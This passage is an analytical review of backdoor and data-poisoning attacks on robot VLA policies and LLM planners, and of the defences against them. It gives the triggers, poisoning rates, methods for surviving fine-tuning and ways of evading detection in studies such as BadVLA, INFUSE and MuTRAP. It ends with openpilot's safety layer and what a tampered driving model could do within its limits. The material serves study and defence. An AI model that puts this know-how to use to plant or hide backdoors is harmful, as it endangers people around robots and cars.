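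The labs' pool is more exposed in one respect because it has only 60 datasets. The average dataset makes up 1.7% of the collection, so an intruder who altered a single lab's files could affect a larger share of the pool than almost any LeRobot user could affect of LeRobot's.

### How recordings can plant a backdoor

A VLA learns by imitation. For each moment in an episode, the training program gives the policy the camera images and the instruction, then compares the movement the policy predicts with the one the person made. It adjusts the policy's weights to reduce the difference. This process does not test whether the person's movement was a sensible response to the instruction.

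Suppose the instruction in most recordings is "put the bowl on the plate", and the arm does that. In a few recordings the instruction is the same, but a blue cup is also on the table and the arm moves the cup instead. A policy that always moves the bowl gets those few recordings wrong. A policy can get every recording right by learning to move the bowl unless the blue cup is there.

The cup is then a trigger, and the hidden behaviour it sets off is a backdoor. The robot works as usual when the cup is not on the table.

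Researchers call this data poisoning. The poisoning rate is the share of all episodes that are poisoned, so a set of 500 episodes with 5 poisoned ones has a rate of 1%.

A poisoned episode can be a genuine recording, in the correct format, of a real arm picking up a cup and putting it down neatly. The only fault is that the movement is paired with the wrong instruction.

### Two experiments

In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared existing attacks on VLAs and found that most made the robot fail or freeze. They then designed BackdoorVLA, which makes the robot carry out an entire task of the attacker's choice. The trigger combines an object in view with the word "magic" in the instruction. The researchers poisoned 4% of the training data and tested three policies in LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for robot arms. They also tried the attack on a real Franka arm whose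 normal job was to put a blue cup on a plate. With the trigger present, it was supposed to put a piece of fried chicken on the plate or, in a second version, in the rubbish bin.

In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (November 2026), Huang, Chen and colleagues reported an attack that poisoned only 1% of the data. The trigger was an object alone, with no change to the instruction. In one group of LIBERO tasks, they replaced 5 of the 500 demonstrations. For a test on a real AgileX arm, they used 200 clean and 2 poisoned demonstrations for each of four tasks.

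| | BackdoorVLA | 1% study |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | 4% | 1% |
| Trigger | Object and word | Object |
| Policies tested in simulation | 3 | 4 |
| Attacker's task completed, simulation | 58.4% | 78.2% |
| Normal task completed without trigger, simulation | 74.7% | 87.4% |
| Attacker's task completed, real arm | 50% | 57.5% |
| Normal task completed without trigger, real arm | 60% | 60% |

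Results varied widely around the averages. With BackdoorVLA, one policy completed the attacker's task every time in one group of simulated tasks, while another did so only 10% of the time in a different group. For the policy OpenVLA, increasing the poisoning rate from 2% to 4% raised the attack's success rate from 61% to 75%, but increasing it to 10% made little further difference.

In the 1% study, the poisoning was hard to detect from performance on normal tasks. In simulation, the poisoned policies scored 3.8 percentage points lower on these tasks than the published results for clean policies. On the real arm, the poisoned policy completed 48 of 80 normal trials and a clean policy completed 50, a difference too small to notice in daily use. Li and colleagues don't report how clean policies performed in the same tests, so it's hard to say how much their attack affected normal performance.

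The 1% result depends on the attacker controlling the training. Huang and colleagues used clean and poisoned demonstrations to update separate parts of the policy, then merged the parts. They also adapted the trigger object's appearance to the policy. Someone who only uploads recordings to the Hub can't decide how a project trains on them.

In the same study, the researchers also tested BackdoorVLA under conditions closer to a stranger's upload, with a 1% poisoning rate, a fixed trigger and ordinary training on all the data mixed together. The robot completed the attacker's task in only 15.5% of trials on average.

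That figure understates the danger, because a robot that didn't finish the attacker's task usually failed at its own. With the trigger present, these policies failed their assigned task in about 78% of trials, compared with 13% for clean policies. An attacker who only wants a robot to fail at a chosen moment might therefore often succeed by uploading recordings.

An uploader could also adapt the trigger. This requires the policy's weights, which anyone can download if the model is open. In one comparison, when Huang and colleagues combined an adapted trigger with ordinary mixed training, the robot completed the attacker's task 68.8% of the time. This may overstate an uploader's chances, since the researchers' method also gives poisoned demonstrations extra training signals that an ordinary project wouldn't supply.

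### Would 100 minutes of recording be enough?

If a project pooled 20,000 episodes, slightly fewer than SmolVLA used, one per cent would be 200 episodes. An attacker would need 100 minutes to record that many at 30 seconds each.

Real community episodes are shorter. Those in the MolmoAct2 selection average about 17 seconds, and SmolVLA's average about 15 if the cameras recorded 30 frames per second. Two hundred 17-second episodes would take just under an hour to record, plus the time to put the objects back between attempts. SmolVLA's datasets average 48 episodes, so the attacker's recordings would fill four or five uploads of ordinary size.

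The recording is clearly easy to make, but it's much less clear that the attack would work. Both experiments poisoned training sets that were small and uniform compared with a community pool. In LIBERO, the poisoned demonstrations, the clean ones and the final tests all used the same simulated arm and similar tables. A real attacker would record on their own desk, while the victim's robot might be in a kitchen. The policy might learn to respond to the blue cup only on the attacker's desk. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explored new environments or arrangements of objects.

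Mixing in other data may also weaken the attack. In MolmoAct2's pretraining, about 27% of the training examples came from community recordings of two cheap robot arms, the SO-100 and its successor, the SO-101. If 1% of those recordings were poisoned, roughly 0.3% of all the training data would be poisoned. But the developers also offer a version fine-tuned for these arms. The community recordings are the obvious data for that fine-tuning, so the poisoned share could rise back to about 1%.

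Many users also train a downloaded policy further on their own recordings. In the 1% study, 5,000 steps of extra training on clean data reduced the backdoor's success from 86.4% to 73.4% for one policy, and normal performance fell by 5 points. Extra training probably helps, but it is a poor remedy for a backdoor that nobody knows about. The publisher of a downloaded checkpoint may also have altered it directly.

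The biggest uncertainty is whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned episodes or only on their number. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, but roughly the same number of poisoned documents worked on both.

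If robot policies behave the same way, a larger pool gives no protection. According to Hugging Face, people had shared about 137,000 episodes for the SO-100 and SO-101. An attacker's 200 episodes would be only 0.15% of those. If success depends on the attacker's share of the pool instead, reaching 1% would take about 1,370 episodes, still only six or seven hours of recording.

It is unclear whether anyone has tested this for robot policies. Li and colleagues compared poisoning rates of 2%, 4% and 10% on the same benchmark datasets, so the number and the share of poisoned episodes rose together. A simple experiment could separate the two by keeping the poisoned episodes fixed and adding more clean ones, though training on the larger pools would be expensive.

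Robots may be harder to poison than the language models, which only had to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. A robot has to reach for an object, grip it, lift it and put it in the right place. Huang and colleagues found that the weaker attacks nearly always made the robot approach the trigger object, and that most of the failures came later, often when it had to let go of the object or set it down. Two hundred episodes may teach a policy to reach for a cup in an unfamiliar kitchen but not to do anything useful with it, though reaching for the wrong object can be harmful in itself.

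### Checking the recordings

Neither study tested a way to find poisoned recordings before training. Li and colleagues tested several defences that act while the robot is running. The only one that stopped BackdoorVLA was protective text added to every instruction, but it also stopped the robot from completing any normal task.

Watching the recordings is the most direct check. At 30 frames per second, SmolVLA's training data lasts about 98 hours, so one person could watch it at normal speed in two and a half working weeks. This would be tedious but feasible for a company that is already paying for the training. A viewer with the instruction on the screen could notice an arm that moves the cup when the instruction mentions only the bowl. Viewers would miss some cases because they were tired or assumed that the contributor had typed the wrong description.

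A vision-language model could do a first pass for much less. SmolVLA and MolmoAct2 already use such models to rewrite task descriptions. The models could also compare each new description with the old one and send serious disagreements to a person. There would be many false alarms, because honest contributors often write descriptions like "lerobot_test".

Rewriting the descriptions may prevent some attacks. Fang and colleagues have a model describe each demonstration from sample frames and the original instruction. If the model writes "put the cup on the plate", the poisoned recording becomes a correctly labelled example of moving a cup. The rewriting could also remove a trigger word such as "magic". But the model might repeat an error in the original instruction. Shukor and colleagues generated descriptions from sample frames of each dataset, so a few poisoned episodes among many clean ones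 could easily keep a false description. Neither project designed this step as a defence, but it would be worth testing as one.

Replaying an episode means sending the recorded commands to a robot or simulator again and checking that the same thing happens. This can expose corrupted files and faked movements. It would not have caught the poisoned LIBERO demonstrations in the 1% study, because the arm does pick up the cup in them, and Huang and colleagues had already replayed them successfully as part of their quality control. Replay is also impractical for recordings from a stranger's home, since the project would need to recreate the scene.

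Outlier detection looks for recordings that differ from the rest. It works best within one dataset, where five episodes of moving a cup might stand out among 45 of moving a bowl. An attacker could avoid detection by making a whole dataset in which the cup is always present. The method reveals little across a community pool, where almost every recording is unusual because people use different rooms, cameras and objects. That variety is much of the reason for using their data. A strict filter would probably remove valuable recordings from an unusual kitchen before it removed a tidy, poisoned recording from a desk.

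### Checking the contributors

A project could instead check who made each recording. *Open X-Embodiment* gets most of its protection this way, because a lab has a reputation to lose and its members are easy to contact. Identity checks would also make it easier to remove all of one person's recordings after an incident. But they don't reveal what is in a recording, and someone with a stolen account can get around them. Many LeRobot users are also hobbyists, who may not want to show identity documents just to share a video.

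Limiting how much data each contributor can supply would reduce the damage any one account can do. The SmolVLA paper doesn't mention such a limit, and one account supplied more than 30 of the model's 481 datasets. Those datasets show no sign of problems, but a single stolen password could have exposed them all to tampering.

Suppose the project with 20,000 episodes accepted no more than 0.1%, or 20 episodes, from each person. An attacker with 200 episodes would then need ten accounts, which are free. Limits therefore work only if the project also checks that the accounts belong to different people. They also discard honest contributions. The average contributor to the MolmoAct2 selection supplied about 100 episodes, and a 0.1% limit would keep 38 of them. If the number of poisoned episodes matters more than their share, the limit should be a fixed number that doesn't grow with the pool.

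The last option is to retrain the policy without one source and see what changes. Testing every source this way in a pool with 235 contributors would take 235 extra training runs. The results would also be hard to interpret, because removing an honest source can change a policy a great deal. When O'Neill and colleagues left out one large dataset called Bridge, their policy's success rate on skills learned from other robots' recordings fell from 75.8% to 42.8%. Removing a poisoned source, however, might barely affect normal tasks. The difference would appear only in tests that include the trigger, which the developers don't know.

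Leaving sources out makes more sense after an incident, once developers know that a blue cup triggers the bad behaviour. They could then train on half of the contributors' recordings, test the policy with a blue cup, and keep halving the suspect group. With 235 contributors, they would find a single culprit in about eight rounds, but an attacker who had spread the recordings over several accounts would be much harder to find.

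For this, the developers need to know exactly which recordings they used. Shukor and colleagues list every dataset by name but give no version numbers, and a dataset's owner can change it later. Published descriptions of SmolVLA's pretraining data already differ. The reference list in *PDRVLA* gives a collection of 128 datasets, while the SmolVLA paper counts 481. A signed record of the exact files, made at the time of training, would resolve such differences.

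## Backdoored models passed on for others to build on

A developer who doubts a published dataset can watch its recordings, but someone who downloads a finished checkpoint often can't watch the ones it was trained on, because the publisher may keep them private or describe them falsely. If the publisher is the attacker, the downloader is left with the model's weights, a description and some good test results.

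Unlike someone who uploads recordings to a shared pool, an attacker who trains the model can use as many corrupted examples as they like, choose which parts of the model to change, and test the backdoor before publishing. Malware scanners and the safetensors format don't prevent this, because the backdoor needs no hidden code in the file. A company that trains models for customers could plant a backdoor in the same way.

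### BadVLA: a robot that fails on cue

*BadVLA* (2025) presents an early attack of this kind on VLAs. It treats a VLA as having three parts. The perception part turns camera images into features, lists of numbers that summarise what is in view. The backbone combines these features with the instruction, and the action part produces the movement.

The attacker trains the model in two stages. In the first, they change the perception part so that ordinary images still give nearly the same features as before, but images containing the trigger give very different ones. They then freeze the perception part and train the rest on clean demonstrations only. The action part becomes good at normal tasks but never learns to handle the features that the trigger produces, so the robot moves incorrectly when the trigger appears. Checking every recording from the second stage would reveal nothing wrong, because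 they are all genuine.

BackdoorVLA makes a robot carry out a task the attacker chose, whereas BadVLA only makes it fail. With BadVLA, the arm starts normally, then drifts off its path and misses the object. An observer would probably take this for an ordinary mistake.

The researchers tested the attack on OpenVLA in four groups of LIBERO tasks, with three triggers: a block of pixels added to the image, a red mug and a red stick. Without a trigger, the backdoored models completed 93% to 100% of their tasks, about as many as clean models. With a trigger, they completed no tasks in ten of the twelve combinations of trigger and task group, and 5% in the other two. Clean models still completed at least 93% with the same triggers in view, so the backdoored models didn't fail just because the mug or stick was in the way. The researchers also attacked SpatialVLA, another open model, in a different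 simulator. The backdoored model completed 70% of attempts at each of three tasks without the trigger and none with it.

Simple defences barely helped. The researchers compressed the camera images heavily, which removes fine detail, and in a separate test added random noise. They measured attack success as the share of normal performance that the robot loses when the trigger is present, with a deduction if the backdoor also harms ordinary work. Attack success averaged 97.7% under the heaviest compression and 94.1% under the strongest noise. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) reproduced the attack in *TrustVLA* and found that, with either defence, the robot failed every time it saw the trigger.

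### Does fine-tuning remove the backdoor?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it could overwrite a backdoor by accident. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 disagree about how often that happens.

*BadVLA* took models backdoored on one group of LIBERO tasks and fine-tuned them on clean data for each of the other three groups. Across the twelve combinations, attack success rates ranged from 71% to 100% and averaged 93%.

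*Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that the same attack mostly faded when they planted backdoors in general-purpose models and then fine-tuned the models on clean data for new tasks, as an ordinary user would. They also designed a new attack, INFUSE, to survive this fine-tuning. The table gives the average attack success after clean fine-tuning.

| Model and setting | BadVLA | INFUSE |
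|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 31.7% | 95.3% |
| pi0.5 (successor to pi0), simulation | 45.2% | 85.9% |
| SpatialVLA, simulation | 39.4% | 91.7% |
| OpenVLA, real Franka arm | 36.6% | 79.8% |

To design INFUSE, the researchers fine-tuned clean models for several tasks and measured how much each part changed. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than those that handle the arm's position and movements. The researchers then put the backdoor only in the parts that hardly change. Attack success after fine-tuning depended largely on this placement. It fell to 42.2% when they spread the backdoor over the whole model, and to 10.8% when they put it in the parts that change most.

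It isn't clear why the two papers disagree about BadVLA. That attack puts its backdoor in the perception part of the model. Zhou and colleagues measured hardly any change in that part during fine-tuning, so the backdoor should survive. They had an interest in showing that the older attack was weak, although nothing suggests that they tested it unfairly.

The evidence for INFUSE is stronger because a separate group, Fu and colleagues, has repeated the result. They fine-tuned INFUSE models on clean data and ran 2,000 simulated attempts with the trigger present. The robot failed in all of them, but it completed 93% to 98% of its tasks without the trigger.

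The result on the real arm is less convincing because even the clean model completed only 29.3% of the tasks. Putting a blue mug on the table reduced the backdoored model's success from 28.3% to about 5%. That is a large relative drop, but sabotage is hard to measure precisely on a robot that usually fails even without it.

Other attacks fall between these extremes. In the study that poisoned 1% of the demonstrations, further training on clean data weakened the backdoor only slightly. *State Backdoor* (2026) uses the arm's starting position as the trigger. Its backdoor survived fine-pruning, which removes parts of the network that are mostly inactive on clean data and then retrains the rest.

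A backdoor can survive fine-tuning on clean data, and an attacker who plans for this can make survival likely. Fine-tuning may weaken a cruder backdoor a lot, but a downloader cannot tell which kind they have. Zhou and colleagues describe INFUSE as surviving arbitrary fine-tuning, but they tested it on only a few sets of tasks. A user could deliberately retrain the parts of the model that fine-tuning normally leaves unchanged, though this might damage the general skills that made the model worth downloading.

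A more targeted repair resets some of the model's parts in the hope of removing suspicious changes. When Zhou and colleagues reset up to a fifth of the parts, INFUSE's attack success was still 90.4%. When Fu and colleagues tried the same repair, attack success averaged 60.1%, but it varied from 21% in one group of tasks to 99% in another. A user who tested the repair only on the first group would think it had mostly worked.

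### A trigger word in a robot's planner

Some robots use a language model as a planner, which turns an instruction such as "make coffee" into a list of steps that other software carries out. The model often runs on a central server, and each robot adds a small set of trained numbers that adapts the model to a particular job, such as kitchen work.

Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues at Binghamton University hid a backdoor in this small addition and left the large model untouched (*MuTRAP*, 2025; accepted for IROS 2026, a major robotics conference). Anyone who checked only the language model on the server would miss the backdoor. In their scenario, the attacker either trains the addition or supplies the data for it.

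Researchers tested seven open language models with two trigger words each. When an instruction contained a trigger word, the plans included 97% to 100% of the attacker's steps on average. Without one, the models scored at least 99.4% on a measure of how rarely harmful steps appeared. When plans from five of the models were run in a household simulator, the backdoored planners completed slightly more ordinary tasks on average than the clean ones (70.7% against 68.8% for Llama-2-7B, for example). The differences are small and results varied widely between tasks, but a user choosing by test scores would have picked the backdoored planner.

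The researchers then used a backdoored planner on a mobile robot, an arm mounted on a wheeled base. On a table in front of it were toy fruit, a cutting board, a toy knife and a toy hand. They told the robot to serve an apple and added the nonsense word "herical". The plan started with a sensible step, putting the apple on the cutting board, but then had the robot pick up the knife and cut the toy hand. The demonstration showed that a real robot can carry out such a plan, but the researchers did not measure a success rate.

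The attacker has to get the trigger word into an instruction, which may be difficult if only the owner talks to the robot. BadVLA's trigger could instead be an object, such as a mug that a visitor leaves on the table.

### Checking the plan before the robot moves

When a robot's plan is written in words, another system can check it before the robot acts. Most of the same researchers developed a checker that uses a second language model to judge whether a plan is harmful. It examines the robot's planned actions, so its users don't need to know the trigger or even whether the planner has a backdoor.

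To test the checker, Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *PROTEA*, inserted harmful behaviour into 750 ordinary household plans. They wrote 91 such behaviours, including putting a metal fork in a microwave and throwing away a phone. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. A robot might pour detergent into a glass, carry out other steps, and then pour the detergent into the coffee maker.

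The simplest version of the checker checks the whole plan at once. The full version, PROTEA, leaves out irrelevant objects, checks one step at a time and tracks how the room has changed. The table compares the two versions for the three language models that did best with the simplest one.

| Model used as checker | Harmful plans caught, whole plan | Correct alarms, whole plan | Harmful plans caught, PROTEA | Correct alarms, PROTEA |
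|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

With these models, PROTEA raised more false alarms and caught no more harmful plans, apart from a negligible gain for one of them. Seeing one step at a time made them flag too much, such as a robot approaching a bin before it had thrown anything away. Three other models did much worse with the simple version. Llama 3.3 caught 78.7% of the harmful plans, while Mixtral and Phi-4 caught about half. PROTEA helped these three substantially. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones may do better.

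False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real home than in this test. Nearly all of a household robot's plans are harmless, so an even larger share of the alarms would be false, and the owner might soon switch the checker off. Altaweel and colleagues tested the checker on plans they had altered themselves rather than on plans from their backdoored planner. A plan that ends with cutting a hand would presumably be among the easier ones to catch.

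This kind of checker can't read the output of a VLA such as OpenVLA, which produces movements of a few centimetres without a written plan. A series of these movements becomes recognisable as a mistake only after the arm has made it.

### Why a good test score says little about rare scenes

People usually judge a downloaded policy by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. An attacker can choose a trigger that almost never occurs in those tasks.

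Suppose a backdoor's trigger appears in one scene in a million, and a tester tries 1,000 random scenes. The chance that none of them contains the trigger is 0.999999^1000, so the tester has about a 99.9% chance of missing the backdoor. To have a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once, the tester would need about three million scenes. At 30 seconds each, those would take one robot nearly three years of continuous testing.

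Even this calculation overstates the tester's chance of finding the backdoor, because benchmark scenes reuse the same objects and rooms and are not a random sample of the world. If the trigger is a red mug and the benchmark has no red mugs, running it for longer will never reveal the backdoor. The attacker can put a red mug in front of the robot without waiting for one to appear by chance.

A common trigger, such as a red mug in an office, will cause more failures than a rare one, but somebody is more likely to notice the pattern. Testers can look for common triggers by adding everyday objects to their scenes, but anticipating every possible trigger is harder. *FlowHijack* (2026) describes triggers based on the state of an ordinary object or the arrangement of the background, so a scene containing only familiar things could still set off the backdoor.

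### Backdoors with an off switch

A tester who suspects a particular trigger may still see nothing unusual. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (November 2026) described backdoors that need several signals at once and that the attacker can turn off. They trained SmolVLA on demonstrations for the SO-100 arm. In their most elaborate version, the policy misbehaved only when a certain starting position, a pattern in the camera image and a marker word in the instruction occurred together. A different marker word stopped the misbehaviour even if the other two signals were still present.

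With all three signals, the policy predicted the attacker's movement in 71% of cases for one task and 63% for the other. It never did so with any single signal or any pair, so a tester who had discovered two of the three signals would see no attack and might conclude that the model was safe. On clean recordings, the policy still completed 83% to 90% of its tasks.

The researchers also tried a detector that looks for unusual movements, set to flag about 10% of ordinary predictions. It flagged 96% to 98% of the triggered predictions from a reproduction of the older State Backdoor attack, but only 1% to 18% of those from the two new switchable versions, which is little better than chance.

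Two other tests did catch the switchable backdoors on the SO-100 tasks. One compared the policy's movements with and without the trigger, and the other presented the same triggered input twice to see if the bad behaviour recurred. Both require the tester to have the complete trigger already, so they could help an investigator confirm a suspicion after an accident, but not a downloader who doesn't know the trigger.

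Syeda and Elmahallawy planted these backdoors by altering 20% of the demonstrations. Someone uploading to a large shared pool would struggle to supply that much of its data, but someone publishing their own model could easily alter that much of its training data. The researchers measured attack success on 100 recorded camera frames per task, not on a moving arm. Their video of a physical robot isn't evidence that the attack works on a real machine, because they scripted the robot's movements to illustrate the idea.

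Words the attacker didn't choose can also set off these backdoors. When the starting-position signal was present, unfamiliar marker words in the same format set off one version in 10% to 48% of cases. Al Nahian and colleagues saw a similar effect in planners. When they trained a planner with ten trigger words chosen by hand or at random, other words set off the backdoor up to 71.6% of the time. Their own method of choosing trigger words reduced this to 2.5%. Testing a model with a few hundred unusual words takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing, but it will mainly catch careless attackers.

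A backdoor can also make a policy worse at ordinary work. Fu and colleagues had pi0.5 put toy strawberries in a bowl with a real arm. The clean version succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts, while the version with a BadVLA backdoor succeeded in 17 with no trigger in view. A user would need the clean version for comparison to notice the difference. In a second task, stacking blocks, the clean version succeeded 30 times and the backdoored version 28.

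### Searching for the trigger

Software can search for a backdoor trigger by trying to construct an input that makes the model behave abnormally. If a short word or a small image patch has a dramatic effect, the model probably has a backdoor.

Al Nahian and colleagues argue that current tools for finding backdoor triggers in language models are designed for a single dominant trigger. If a model has many triggers, each leaves a weaker statistical trace. The researchers planted up to 20 in one planner, and even the least effective one worked 98.1% of the time. Finding one trigger would show that the model is unsafe, but anyone repairing a planner with 20 would need to find the other 19.

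The search program also has far more possible triggers to try in a VLA, since the trigger may involve an image, a phrase, the arm's position or a combination of them. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Attention Betrays* that triggers combining text and images often escape searches that consider only one kind of input. A search that finds no trigger is therefore only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

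### Looking inside the model

The most promising results come from monitoring a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes when turning an image into a movement. Fu and colleagues found that BadVLA and INFUSE leave similar traces in these activations. A measure of the model's uncertainty normally varies across the image. When a trigger is in view, it becomes unusually uniform, and the later stages of the network give more weight to a small area around the trigger.

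Their defence, TrustVLA, uses these traces while the robot is working:

1. The user records some ordinary runs in which nothing goes wrong, and the software measures the normal range of the internal readings.
2. During later runs, the software raises an alarm if the readings leave that range.
3. It covers small areas of the camera image one after another until it finds one whose removal brings the readings back to normal.
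4. It fills in that area to match the surroundings and gives the edited image to the policy.

In simulation, TrustVLA detected the trigger in 1,989 of 2,000 runs with BadVLA and in all 2,000 with INFUSE. It raised no false alarms in 4,000 ordinary runs. With the trigger in view, the robot's success rate rose from zero to between 84% and 98%, depending on the attack and the tasks. On the real arm, a purple block had reduced success to 1 in 30 attempts on each task. TrustVLA raised this to 15 in 30 on the strawberry task and 24 in 30 on the stacking task. The robot still failed in the other 21 attempts, so detecting a trigger doesn't guarantee recovery.

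These detection rates are high, but they apply to triggers that cover a small area of the image. TrustVLA can't paint over a trigger that is a starting position or a word in the instruction. The user also needs access to the model's internals and enough ordinary runs to measure the normal range. In a separate test, the false-alarm rate was 17% with five clean samples and 2.5% with forty.

An attacker who knows about TrustVLA could train a backdoor to imitate normal readings. Fu and colleagues tried this in two small experiments, and their detector still caught the trigger in all 50 runs of each. Other people may find better ways to evade it now that the method is public. *When Attention Betrays* describes a defence that also looks for abnormal attention and reconstructs part of the image. Several researchers worked on both papers, so they are not fully independent evidence that the approach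 works.

TrustVLA also works only when the trigger appears. It could stop an attack on a robot in use, but someone who has just downloaded a checkpoint can't use it to find out whether the checkpoint has a backdoor.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

All of these are laboratory demonstrations in which the researchers built the backdoored models, chose the triggers and mostly tested the models in simulation. None of the papers reports a backdoored robot model found outside the lab, and there appears to be no publicly known case as of December 2026.

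A lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that shared robotics models contain no backdoors, because few people are looking for them and the available tests could easily miss one. If a robot's owner reported the failures caused by a backdoor as a bug, a maintainer who tried to reproduce them without the trigger would see the robot work normally.

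## Limiting what contributed software can do: openpilot's safety layer

If a downloader can't reliably tell whether a policy has a backdoor, a project can instead limit what any policy can make the machine do. comma.ai does this in openpilot, its open-source driver-assistance system. It runs on a small device that connects to a car, and it takes over the built-in lane keeping and adaptive cruise control. It steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. comma.ai counted about 20,000 users in 2025.

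Many people run modified community versions of openpilot, called forks, and comma encourages this. According to its *How to contribute*, comma considers openpilot mostly feature-complete and immediately closes most pull requests that add features, though forks can offer them. As a result, comma never reviews some of the code that drives its users' cars.

### A small program between the model and the car

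openpilot's driving model is a neural network that turns camera images into a desired movement. Application code on the same device turns that movement into messages for the steering, accelerator and brakes. The network has gradually taken over more of the work. comma first removed the hand-written planner that worked out the steering from the network's predictions. In 2025, *openpilot 0.10* did the same for speed in an experimental mode, which left less readable code between the network and the car's controls.

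Every message then has to pass through the panda, a separate microcontroller with its own small program. comma's *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* explains that the panda has a variable, "controls_allowed", which becomes true when the driver turns on cruise control and false when the driver cancels it or presses the brake. While it is false, the panda blocks commands to steer or accelerate. While it is true, the panda passes on only certain types of message, and only if their values are within fixed limits. The panda reads the brake pedal and the speed from the car's own network, so tampered application code can't just report that the driver isn't braking.

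The panda starts in a silent mode, in which it sends nothing to the car. The README for *opendbc*, the comma project that contains the safety code, also describes a mode that lets every message through. Official comma releases disable that mode, so anyone who wants it has to compile and install the panda's program themselves.

comma concludes that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network, and invites people to experiment with models, tuning and sensors. That is true of the limits on steering and speed. But the company's first safety principle is that the driver must pay attention, and openpilot checks this with another neural network, which watches the driver through a cabin camera. That check runs outside the panda. An attacker who altered both networks could make the car drift while a driver looking at a phone received no warning.

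### The limits

comma's *Safety* page sets two main requirements. The driver must be able to retake control immediately by pressing the brake or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react. comma takes its limits from international standards and translates the steering limit into a time: at the strongest permitted steering, the car needs 0.9 seconds to move 1 m sideways.

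The example values in ISO's *Intelligent transport systems*, a standard for lane-keeping systems, give a similar result. They allow a sideways acceleration of up to 3 m/s² and a jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of up to 5 m/s³. A car that reached 3 m/s² instantly would move 1.2 m sideways in 0.9 seconds. With the jerk limit, it would move about 0.6 m.

How the panda enforces this depends on how a car accepts steering commands. Some cars take a torque, the twisting force on the steering column. An older comma page, *openpilot Safety*, required the torque on Toyotas to take at least 1.5 seconds to rise from zero to its maximum. Other cars take an angle or a curve, which is harder to limit because its effect depends on speed:

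sideways acceleration = speed² × curvature

The tightest curve that comma's code has allowed on Fords has a radius of 50 m, or a curvature of 0.02 per metre. That is a gentle turn at 20 km/h, but at 108 km/h it would need a sideways acceleration of 18 m/s², nearly twice that of gravity and more than the tyres could provide. Because a fixed maximum therefore gives no protection at motorway speeds, the Ford code also limits how quickly the curve can tighten and, above 36 km/h, how far the requested curve can differ from the one the car is following. It also compares two speed readings and withdraws openpilot's permission to control the car if they differ by more than 2 m/s.

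For Teslas, comma designed a simpler rule that sets the same maximum sideways acceleration and jerk at every speed. The company announced the rule in *openpilot 0.9.9* in 2025, along with plans to move Ford, Nissan and some Toyota models to it.

On Fords, the panda has limited acceleration to 2 m/s² and braking to 3.5 m/s². An attacker can use that whole range, even if openpilot normally doesn't. For example, openpilot's code for Toyotas has kept acceleration to 1.5 m/s² for tuning reasons, although the panda would allow 2 m/s².

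### A tampered model asks for full steering

Someone could tamper with a driving model in a fork, or try to poison the recordings that comma trains on. comma accepts driving data from forks if they leave its message definitions unchanged and include only cars that openpilot supports. These conditions keep the data usable, but they don't show whether anyone has falsified it.

Suppose a car is travelling at 108 km/h in the middle of its lane when a tampered model outputs full steering to the left. If the driver hasn't engaged openpilot, the panda blocks the steering command. If openpilot is engaged and the command jumps straight to the maximum, the panda blocks that too. But unaltered application code would normally turn the model's output into a series of smaller steps, which the panda allows.

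So the car turns left as sharply as the limits allow. After 0.9 seconds it has moved 1 m to the left. A car 1.8 m wide in a 3.5 m lane has only 85 cm on each side, so it is already crossing the line. At the same sideways acceleration, it would have moved nearly 3 m after 1.5 seconds.

The outcome then depends on the driver. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* says that the fastest human responses take a fraction of a second, but responses that require thought can take tens of seconds. A sudden turn is probably one of the easier things to react to. When the driver brakes, the panda stops passing on steering commands, but by then the car is moving sideways at about 2 m/s and the driver still has to steer it back. The limits have reduced a violent swerve to a fast lane change, which might only frighten the driver on an empty road but could cause a crash if there is a lorry in the next lane.

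A patient attacker would request less than the maximum steering. A sideways acceleration of 0.5 m/s², a sixth of the ISO example, feels like an ordinary bend but moves a car 1 m in two seconds, which could kill someone if the car moves towards oncoming traffic. The model could also brake at 3.5 m/s² on a clear motorway, stopping the car in under nine seconds with traffic behind it. Both manoeuvres are within the limits, and both are sometimes correct. The panda has no camera, so it can't detect when they are wrong.

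The model could also fail to act when it should. If it had learned to ignore a stopped vehicle with a particular sticker on the back, it would not command braking, and the safety layer would have no forbidden command to block. comma says drivers can rely on the car not to do things like jerk the wheel, but must never rely on it to take an action. The car's own emergency braking might still help. openpilot leaves it working on Teslas, and on Fords the panda blocks any message that would disable it.

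### Testing and changing the safety code

The panda's program is much easier to check than a driving model. comma applies MISRA C, a set of rules for safety-critical C code, and treats compiler warnings as errors. Every supported car variant has its own tests, and together the tests must run every line of the safety code. comma also uses mutation testing, which deliberately introduces faults into the code to see whether the tests detect them.

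According to *openpilot 0.11*, released in 2026, the mutation tests went from taking 45 minutes to 30 seconds after comma replaced an outside tool with its own. The release notes describe the safety checks as comparisons with thresholds, so the tests only need to try values close to each threshold. No comparable shortcut exists for testing a neural network. At the same time, comma removed six outside packages from the project, leaving fewer openings for an attack like the one on Ultralytics.

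However, contributors also write some of the safety code. Most support for new cars comes from the community, and comma pays bounties for it. A new car often needs new safety code, because the code on the panda has to specify which messages control that car and what values are reasonable. comma does the final safety validation before it officially supports a car.

In *Toyota*, chrispypatt (2024) proposed letting openpilot control the speed of some newer Toyotas. The change included safety code, and at one point the mutation tests failed. The reviewer, Jason Young, rejected the first version of the new tests and suggested one to confirm that an older type of message could no longer make these cars accelerate. When the code was ready, 11 months after the proposal, Young still held it for comma's own review because of the safety code. A comma developer replied that he could merge it, since the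 feature worked only in debug builds.

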